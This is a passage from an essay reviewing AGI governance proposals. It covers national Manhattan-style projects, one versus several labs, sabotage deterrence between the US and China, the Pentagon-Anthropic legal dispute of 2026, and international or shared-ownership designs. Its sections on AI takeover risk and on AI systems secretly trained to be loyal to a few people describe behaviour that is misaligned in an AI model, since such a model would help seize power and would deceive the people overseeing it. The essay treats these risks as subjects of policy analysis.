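He also cared about who would control superintelligence. He expected it to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and wrote that "you can't have random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button". He argued that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders had restrained the American government for centuries, whereas the governance structures of AI companies had "collapsed the first time they were tested". He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because even the vice-president had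 not known about the Manhattan Project during the Second World War.

Aschenbrenner expected the government's relationship with the companies to be something like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which would not require buying them. It might take the form of a joint venture that the leading laboratories would join more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and companies would develop civilian uses later.

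He called his main claim a prediction, but he also thought a government project was the least bad choice. He admitted that he was not confident a government would be competent and that he would normally oppose heavy state involvement in technology. He wrote that he had felt the same way about AGI "until I joined an AI lab". His account of changing his mind is clear and the cause is believable, though he gave it two months after losing his job at the lab.

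Aschenbrenner expected Washington to act on AI because it had responded late but forcefully to earlier crises. In early 2020 it ignored Covid for weeks and then spent trillions of dollars. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 from the government for his work on nuclear fission, and the full effort to build a bomb began more than two years after Einstein's letter to the president. So far Washington has not done the same with AI. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology were right or on track. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed.

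### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the idea got official backing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, which contained 32 recommendations.

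The specific measures were more modest than the name suggested. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defence would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. Companies would still do much of the work, with public money and priority access to materials. Neither measure dealt with keeping AGI under control. The Commission wanted only the lead itself, while Aschenbrenner wanted it partly so that the project could slow down without being overtaken.

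One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics answered that the full report, at almost 800 pages, contained no evidence for this. China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its targets were those of an ordinary industrial policy. The critics recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact it had only four. China may have had secret plans for AGI, but if it didn't, a public American race would have given it a good reason to make them.

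### One project or several?

In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson published a careful analysis for Forethought of what would change if the West had one AGI project instead of several.

A single project would mostly stop racing between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. But the government could instead reduce racing by regulating several companies. Merging them would also end any "race to the top" of the kind Amodei hoped for, in which rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research.

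The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's chips might speed up American development and lengthen America's lead, which would leave more time to pause before superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are 24 months from AGI and China is 30 months away. If a merger cuts the American timeline to 18 months, the lead grows from 6 months to 12. But if China responds by merging its own projects and cuts its timeline to 22 months, the lead falls to 4.

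The merger might not save time either, because large government projects are bureaucratic and fewer teams produce fewer new ideas. One reader pointed out that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, managing and fixing faults, so a single project would probably be run less well than the best of several companies. Hadshar and Davidson also thought that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, however large its lead.

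A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and the government would help defend them. It would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson therefore thought a merger was more likely to keep weights from terrorists and small states than from China. A reader who also worried about extra projects on other grounds, discussed below, gave an example with made-up numbers. If a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project, but only a 33% chance of robbing each of three smaller ones, the chance of at least one theft from the three is 70% (1 − 0.67³).

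Hadshar and Davidson worried most about the concentration of power. They argued that a single project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, and would be under less pressure to sell its best systems to others. It would also work more closely with the government, nearly merging two centres of power. Its designers could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But unlike a company in a competitive market, which must sell its products to survive, the project would sell them only as long as its rules required it to. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its rules.

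| Question | Hadshar and Davidson's best guess | What could change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Would one project make AI takeover much less likely? | No, because regulation could limit racing in the West, and racing with China would probably get worse | Regulation fails, or China cannot speed up |
| Would it make America much more likely to beat China? | No, because China would respond | China lacks the chips to respond |
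| Is it needed to protect the weights? | No, because the government could protect several projects | Only a single project turns out to be defensible |
| Would it concentrate power dangerously? | Yes | Somebody designs checks that would hold |

They concluded that a merger would probably be bad, but they were very unsure, and thought that anyone confident it would be good was mistaken. They also thought that designing a project well mattered more than whether there was only one. Their conclusion depends partly on how they compare two dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who puts it at 50% could accept all their other arguments and still want the merger.

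They also disagreed with Aschenbrenner's claim that a merger was inevitable. They expected rising costs to reduce the number of projects, but argued that a second developer could still enter and make a profit if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train. They added that antitrust law discourages monopolies, and that a government can be deeply involved in AGI through contracts without merging the projects.

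### Does every project add a chance of disaster?

The best objection to their analysis came from a reader who compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Most of the balls might be harmless, but a few are misaligned systems that could destroy or subdue humanity. More projects mean more draws, so the risk rises even if nobody is racing. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

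The argument assumes that a good AGI cannot protect people from a bad one that arrives a few months later. The reader thought attack was easier than defence because humans die easily and are vulnerable to threats against their families. Yudkowsky's 2008 table had depended on the same question.

Davidson replied that one responsible company might save everyone by discovering how to align AI and sharing the method, or by producing evidence of danger so convincing that governments and rivals had to act. He argued that this was more likely with five projects than with one. He expected this benefit to outweigh the extra danger for the next few years, but thought the balance could easily reverse once AI could invent weapons capable of ending the world. The reader doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, and said that any regulator strict enough to stop the careless ones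 would itself be a form of centralization.

The arithmetic probably overstates the difference. Companies use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so if one company's approach to alignment fails, the others' may well fail too. A single project would also train many models, each another draw from the urn. If the project were racing China, it might draw as often as five companies would. The reader's argument therefore supports merging projects only if the merged project uses its position to slow down.

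### How China might respond

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would not let the United States finish such a Manhattan Project. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI companies. They reasoned that a superintelligence might kill everybody if the Americans lost control of it and would put China at their mercy if they kept control, so the Chinese government would have good reason to stop the project either way.

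It would also have many ways to do so. Spies could bribe or blackmail staff into tampering with the training data, and hackers could quietly spoil a training run to make the model mediocre. If that failed, they could attack the cooling systems or a nearby power station, and the last resort would be missiles. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers would still be a threat.

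Hendrycks and colleagues called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They thought it already existed and could be stable. They wanted each country to make clear what would provoke it, build its data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of them to be reassured. Countries would continue to compete in ordinary AI and to keep chips from terrorists, but none could rush to build superintelligence.

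*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this sort of stability requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for other governments to watch and sabotage the project. Sabotage is also easiest while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, which could change. Aschenbrenner wanted to remove the security weaknesses that this plan relies on. If he got his way, China would have to decide whether to attack before the last weakness was fixed.

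A private company close to superintelligence would also frighten China, and would probably be easier to sabotage than a government project. The threat of sabotage is therefore an argument against anyone building superintelligence in a hurry. It applies most strongly to a national project, which would put its best people and machines in one place and might openly aim at dominance.

Three months earlier, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the assumptions of people who want America to race. These people believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman argued that if this is true, a country that races has to avoid three dangers.

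The first risk is war, because a rival that understands what it is about to lose has reason to strike while it still can. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, since a project that uses so much electricity and so many chips is hard to hide. China might hold back if it thought it could win, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem either, since a project with poor security would help China keep up and a secure one might provoke an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their paper, warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

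The next risk is loss of control. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very rapidly, because otherwise other countries could keep up or intervene. Rapid improvement would also leave researchers the least time to find new ways of controlling it. Finally, anyone who controls a system stronger than every army also has a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy, even though the aim was to defend it.

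People who favour racing often say that it is unavoidable. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will build it. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse their choice, even if they cared only about Americans.

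Katzke and Futerman called this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is more than 1/9. Inspections would only have to give each country good reason to believe that the chance is that high.

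However, this result depends on how much a country gains by racing while the other holds back. If that were worth 11 instead of 2, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and trust would not help. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because of the three dangers. Aschenbrenner thought a competent project could survive those dangers, and he feared what China would do if it won. So he and his critics disagreed more about whether an American victory would be worth having than about game theory.

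### AI-enabled coups

Davidson and Hadshar returned to the danger of concentrated power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report they wrote with Lukas Finnveden for Forethought in April 2025. People who seize power usually need help from soldiers, officials and many others, any of whom may refuse. Advanced AI could do the work of these helpers, so a leader might openly replace them with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone inside a laboratory might train systems to be secretly loyal to a few people, then supply those systems to the army or the government. Or a small group might keep exclusive access to the AI systems that are best at planning and hacking.

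This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that the American government can safely control superintelligence because it already controls the army. As he said, the army is safe partly because generals can refuse illegal orders, and AI systems that obey everything would remove that protection. A single project would also make secret loyalties harder to discover, because fewer independent experts would be able to look for them.

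The dangers described in the report apply to company executives as well as presidents, so it doesn't show that AGI is safer in private hands. Aschenbrenner had himself warned that an executive with superintelligence might overthrow the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended rules against AI assisting in a coup, independent checks for secret loyalties in AI systems, and access to the strongest systems for several institutions. All three measures would be useful whoever built AGI, but shared access is much easier to arrange if more than one organization builds it.

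### Rules for companies and rules for a project

Many proposals in this debate fall between leaving companies alone and merging them. Hadshar and Davidson suggested letting several companies keep building AGI, but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. The leading company might have to offer cheap access to models close to its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. These rules would stop it from getting too far ahead. The government could also provide security itself, or set strict security standards and leave companies to pay to meet them.

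A limited merger is also possible, in which a public project would do only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. In practice, this could look a lot like Aschenbrenner's joint venture. The main difference is whether anyone outside the project may train a comparable model.

Others worked on making a full merger safer. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covered issues including leaks in the hardware, the chain of command and who would own the project. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposed detailed rules for a project under direct government control in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

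Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would give binding authority. Researchers would have to show the board evidence that a model was safe at several points: before and after the first stage of training, before anyone used it inside the project, and before it got access to more systems. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. She expected that the evidence would often be too weak and the project would have to pause.

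Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run, as a worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people. The president could order a halt too, but only through a designated person on site, because the data centre would have no outside connection. Urgent warnings would travel on a system like one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could send a representative to argue their case anonymously.

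Hastings-Woodhouse saw one clear advantage in a national project over private development. A company may relax its safety rules if a careless rival is overtaking it, as Anthropic's policy explicitly allowed, but a national project would have no domestic rival. It would still be competing with China, though, and a president who had founded the project to win would be under pressure to ignore the board. OpenAI's directors had also had binding authority on paper. The directors on her board would be less vulnerable to employees leaving for a competitor, but they would depend on Congress to defend them in a dispute that the public might not know about.

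### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over Claude showed how the American government might treat companies that limit its use of their AI. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon had used Claude for military purposes since 2024. Anthropic demanded assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The argument was mostly about who had the right to decide how Claude was used, because the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but the government still rejected any restrictions, as Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

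On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that both men did this in social media posts that cited no legal authority. The label stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) said in its court brief that it did not receive it until 19 March.

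The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that Anthropic had to sue twice because different courts review decisions under each law. A California judge temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. In August the court ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public comments about safe uses of Claude, according to *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, from Mealey's.

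In the Washington case, the appeals court sided with the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reports. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026), and the court upheld it on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Two judges found "ample support" for the label and one dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to integrate Claude was a national-security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on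 Pentagon Label*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even if they have shown no hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also said the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation stands and a court has ruled against the other.

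Aschenbrenner had written that AGI would need the government "regardless of the Administration", and this dispute makes that harder to accept. A government that labels a company a security risk after the company asks for limits on domestic surveillance might treat a cautious board or a dissenting researcher the same way. The courts provided some of the restraint he was counting on when the company won in California. But the appeals court was reluctant to interfere during a conflict, and a government racing China to superintelligence could nearly always claim an emergency.

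The government's side has a good argument too. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to dictate military policy, and voters can remove a president but not the company's head. People who object to unelected executives controlling superintelligence should also be uneasy about an unelected executive deciding how an army may use AI tools. Aschenbrenner's point about the chain of command still holds, but his case also depends on the government obeying the law even when that is inconvenient.

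The dispute also bears on Hadshar and Davidson's case for several projects. Anthropic could refuse, explain why in public and sue because it was a separate company with other customers. In a single national project, its researchers could only have objected internally or resigned. But an independent company cannot prevent something that a competitor is willing to do, and Google signed a Pentagon contract without the restrictions that Turner had wanted.

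Katzke and Futerman had named Dario Amodei among the advocates of an American-led effort, because in October 2024 he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". His company's refusal in 2026 is consistent with that call, because someone can want democracies to have the strongest AI and still want limits on what they do with it, especially to their own citizens.

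## 2023 to 2026: Designs for an international project or shared ownership

Even a well-designed US project would give no vote to the 96% of people who live outside the United States. Since 2023, several safety thinkers have proposed that countries build AGI together, or that people all over the world own shares in it.

### Why the idea came back

Governments had little reason to listen when Bostrom argued for collaboration in 2014. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave them a reason and set off a rush of investment. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an April 2023 essay for the *Financial Times*, the investor Ian Hogarth compared the $23 million that the AGI start-up DeepMind received in 2012 with the $20 billion that at least eight organisations had raised by 2023.

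Hogarth described a dinner in London that February at which an AI researcher told him that AGI was "possible from now onwards". At home he thought about his four-year-old and grew angry that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect every life on Earth. He felt partly responsible because he had invested in Anthropic. Many people at the leading laboratories had admitted to him that they had no way to slow down together, and he thought they would welcome governments stepping in.

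The essay shows what alarmed Hogarth, but his idea of sharing AI between countries predates ChatGPT. He had written in 2018 that AI should become a global public good. The idea was not new to OpenAI either, where Brockman had tentatively planned a "government project" in 2017. The bigger change was that the British government was now listening. Two months after the essay appeared, it chose Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce, and that November it hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

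### The designs of 2023

Hogarth called his design "The Island" and presented it as a thought experiment. Experts trying to build what he called God-like AI would work in one highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts to build it would be illegal, and companies could sell a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe. He wanted regulators to treat narrower AI much as they treat new medicines. He cited CERN, which European governments run jointly, as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of dangerous research.

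Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an institution based on a similar idea. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on development by everyone else. They deliberately left aside whether countries would agree to this. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote, added a global cap on computing power so that MAGIC's researchers could study how to control powerful systems without racing anyone. They would build more capable systems only after world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe.

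Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that no regulation would be perfect, so somebody had to research defences against rogue AI. He proposed that a network of highly secure public laboratories in different countries do this under multilateral oversight. He wanted several laboratories so that no single failure or takeover would be fatal.

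The phrase "CERN for AI" covered different plans. In March 2023 the German nonprofit LAION petitioned for a publicly funded supercomputer on which researchers would train large open-source models. That July a group of academics and company researchers, including Bengio, described a joint project that would work only on safety. Neither plan would have stopped companies from building AGI. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, an article promoting MAGIC, also invoked CERN, but for a project that would take AGI away from private companies.

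OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published on 22 May 2023, suggested that major governments "could set up a project that many current efforts become part of". Alternatively, everyone could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improved each year. In either case, an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The three men thought that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and might fail even then.

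| Design | Who may build | Who votes | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Island | Experts at one sealed site | Governments, if it followed CERN | Governments, by outlawing all other attempts |
| MAGIC | The consortium alone | Member states, with advice from AI experts | Member states, through a moratorium and a cap on computing |
| Bengio's network | Several public laboratories, for defence; companies under regulation | A multilateral oversight body | National regulators, backed by treaties |
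| CERN for AI (LAION's version) | A public laboratory, alongside companies | Participating governments | Nobody, since it bans nothing |
| OpenAI's suggestion | A joint project, or companies under a speed limit | Left open, though the public should set the limits "democratically" | An international inspectorate |

These designs deal more with who must not build AGI than with how the owners of a joint project would settle disagreements. Suppose the Island's experts declare a system safe, and France wants to release it but Japan doesn't. Hogarth's essay doesn't explain how the owners would decide, though the decision would matter a great deal.

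The Island and MAGIC also depend on a worldwide ban on building AGI outside the project. Governments that could enforce such a ban could also forbid everyone from building it, a policy Miotti later campaigned for. LAION's laboratory would be far easier to set up, but it would add another competitor to the race.

### What happened with satellites

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, took his voting rules from Intelsat, a consortium that had succeeded in building the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, recounts its history.

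In the early 1960s the United States had a long lead in satellite communications and could have built a satellite network alone. The telephone company AT&T wanted to do so, with a system that would mainly have served rich countries. President Kennedy's government wanted to reach poorer countries too, partly to win them over from the Soviet Union. Congress created a company called COMSAT in 1962 to work with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to share ownership of the system, which became known as Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

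Each country's votes depended on how much it used the network. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But on 14 kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% from its partners, which it could not get without some Europeans. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

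MacAskill and Hadshar say the negotiations took only two years because the Americans were in a hurry, kept the United Nations and poorer countries out of the first talks, and called the agreement temporary. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%.

The promise of a better deal later may be worth much less for AGI than it was for satellites. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait. A country that leads in AGI might use it to get further ahead, and might no longer need its partners by the time they renegotiated. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that if American dominance is growing, Washington has less reason to give up later influence in exchange for speed. Unlike a satellite network, AGI might also overthrow its owners.

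But America's allies have something to bargain with that they lacked in the 1960s. The most advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. This could win the allies better terms, but it might also slow the negotiations.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026 MacAskill published a full proposal through Forethought, with a draft treaty in plain English. The proposal has nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because chipmakers depend on them. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group because including it might make it harder for China to join. Any other country, including China, may buy in later, as may companies worth more than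 $1 trillion.

| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages |

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan in which countries vote in proportion to their shares, while companies get profits but no votes. Most questions need only a simple majority, which the United States holds. Two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders are needed for major decisions, including which company gets the contract, what values the AI should have, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. The plan gives other countries real influence, but only over a few decisions, so that the United States might accept it and the project wouldn't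 become too bureaucratic.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would favour useful abilities over dangerous ones but would eventually build superintelligence. Outside the project, nobody in a member country could use more than 10^27 operations to train a model without permission. The project could change this limit, which is a hundred times the European Union's threshold. To get permission, a developer would have to accept inspections showing that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research.

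Countries that stay out but respect the limit count as "in good standing". They get a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break the limit lose all trade in AI and its products.

Half of the data centres would be in the United States. To stop it from seizing the project, the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. All these arrangements are temporary under the treaty. Permanent ones would follow within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

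MacAskill thinks a project run by a coalition of democracies would be safer than an American one because each partner would fear being dominated by the others and so insist on checks. He argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a coalition of them is safer than any one leader. With a monopoly, the project could also stop for a few months at a dangerous moment more easily than private companies could. He would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for that kind of control, so he accepts training runs that bring AGI sooner. He considers a United Nations project more legitimate, but less feasible and liable to be deadlocked in the Security Council.

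Because American companies are ahead, Washington would need a reason to make concessions. MacAskill suggests shared costs, foreign talent and a guaranteed supply of chips. If that isn't enough, US allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China, or start a rival project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. He admits that such threats are far from likely at present. He expects them to become more believable if political leaders come to think an intelligence explosion is close, but he thinks leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet.

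He says at the start of the proposal that it is closer to work in progress than to a finished publication, and that he does not currently plan to pursue this line of research. In a footnote, he adds that he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. This moved him back towards regulated companies, though he still tentatively calls an international project the most desirable of the feasible options.

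### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom favored a design closer to private development. In his model of July 2025, regulated companies sell shares to the whole world. He points out that the existing industry already works roughly this way, and he wants to move it closer to the ideal and, perhaps more importantly, to discourage governments from nationalizing it.

His most detailed example is a single American company, "AGI Corp". Anyone could buy ordinary shares. Shares with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI, and the founders might hold those with the most votes. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, could each own up to perhaps 20%. Charities that work for all humanity would ideally own a good part of the rest.

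The United States could still forbid a dangerous product, halt the training of more advanced models or vet the staff. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make the promise believable, the company could keep data centres and copies of its model weights abroad. It could also give a group of countries keys to its American data centres, which would shut down if enough of those countries stopped sending a signal.

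All this relies on property law, which Bostrom thinks may hold up better than a new institution created for AGI. Rich and powerful people would own shares, so they would have a selfish reason to defend everyone's property rights. He later cited the atomic bomb as a warning about the alternative. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 to share the work on the bomb, and in 1944 they promised to keep cooperating after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended the cooperation, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. A foreign shareholder whose property the government takes can at least sue for compensation under the American constitution.

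Shares are also meant to calm rivals. If China owns part of the leading company, it will profit from American success and have a small say in how the company behaves. Bostrom doesn't think this would persuade China to give up its own projects today, but it might make them smaller or less urgent. If the dangers of racing became overwhelmingly clear, a stake in the leading company might be enough to persuade China to step back from the race.

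He first argues that nationalization would be unfair, because an American project would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He compares the two models by their Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans shared control of AGI equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares, and adds that taxes on the company and its shareholders would spread the gains more widely.

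This comparison is less favourable to shareholders than it looks. The richest 1%, about 80 million people, own almost half of the world's wealth and probably more than half of its shares. In the American project, more than 300 million people would each have an equal say. The Gini coefficient includes the billions of people who would have nothing in either case, and it doesn't measure which group a few people could dominate more easily. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks whether any realistic alternative would give them more.

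He has other reasons for preferring companies. Investors, rather than governments, could pay for the work. The current heads of AI companies would resist his model less than losing their companies. And a dangerous step would need the consent of both the company and the host government, whereas a national project needs only the government's. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that a company may not be free to withhold its consent, though the Pentagon didn't seize any shares.

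### What a fifth of AGI would buy

If China bought 20% of each project, the votes in MacAskill's project would be 52% for the United States, 15% for the other founders, 20% for China and 13% for everyone else. This count leaves out China's portion of the shares that MacAskill reserves for countries in good standing.

The United States could make any ordinary decision alone. A major decision would need about 67 votes, which the United States could reach with China (72 in all) or with the other eight founders (exactly 67), so China would have no veto. But the United States and China could together outvote Britain, Japan and all the other founders on what values the AI should have. MacAskill's summary prevents this by requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but his draft treaty omits that requirement.

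The omission matters even more at the start. Companies can't vote, and the draft doesn't make clear whether the shares reserved for non-members carry votes. If they don't, and nobody has yet bought any of the 23%, the United States has 52 of the 67 votes, or 78%, and can make even major decisions by itself. The American share of the vote stays above two thirds until voting shares reach 78% of all shares. The allies' veto therefore depends on the founders' test, and a treaty without it would offer them much less than the summary does.

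Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, three classes of shares in AGI Corp with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the company had 900 ordinary shares with one vote each, 90 in the middle class and 10 in the top class, there would be 900 + 900 + 10,000 = 11,800 votes. The founders, holding all 10 top-class shares, would get 1% of the profits and 85% of the votes. If China bought 200 ordinary shares, it would get 20% of the profits and 1.7% of the votes. If it accepted the common rules and was able to buy all 90 middle-class shares along with 110 ordinary ones, it would get 8.6% of the votes.

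Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be spread widely, and his model does not require such lopsided numbers. But founders who already control their companies have no obvious reason to give up that control. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, its co-founders kept a majority of the general votes. Such a sale spreads the profits as Bostrom hoped but leaves most of the power with those who already had it.

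| | MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI | Bostrom's open global investment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed to set up | Probably years, though Intelsat took two; needs a treaty and huge public funding | Can start at once, because companies and stock markets exist; strong guarantees for foreigners would take longer |
| Safety | A monopoly could pause, but larger training runs would bring AGI sooner | Depends on the host's rules; several companies would still race unless the host favoured one |
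| Distribution of power | The United States runs it day to day; allies can block major decisions if the founders' test survives | Shareholders and the host government share control; founders may keep most votes |
| Appeal to China | May join and profit, but not as a founder; loses AI trade if it breaks the limit | May buy shares without closing its own projects, but must trust American law |

### Objections and replies

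A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from leaking out of a project with many members, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. MacAskill responded in 2026 by proposing to start with countries that mostly know how to keep one another's secrets, and to split up the model weights. These measures help prevent theft of a finished model, but they do less to stop a researcher from going home with the ideas behind it. Bostrom raises the same worry about a CERN for AGI.

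MacAskill himself doubted that Washington would let foreign leaders switch off data centres in Texas. He mentioned a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would be easier to accept but a weaker check, since the United States would presumably own the largest fraction.

China's refusal to join would be a harder problem. The project would then look to the Chinese government much like the American project that Hendrycks and colleagues expected China to sabotage, but with more money and eight more countries behind it. MacAskill hopes that profits and promises will persuade outsiders to cooperate. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, a government afraid for its survival might not trust such promises, however generous.

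Wei Dai criticized Bostrom's proposal for rewarding founders and early investors who, in Dai's view, had made catastrophe more likely. Dai had turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to the danger. Bostrom replied that society should be slow to take property from people who had followed the existing rules, but that it could tax enormous gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion. Such a tax would reduce the rewards Dai objected to, but a founder who could keep most of a trillion dollars would still have a strong incentive to hurry.

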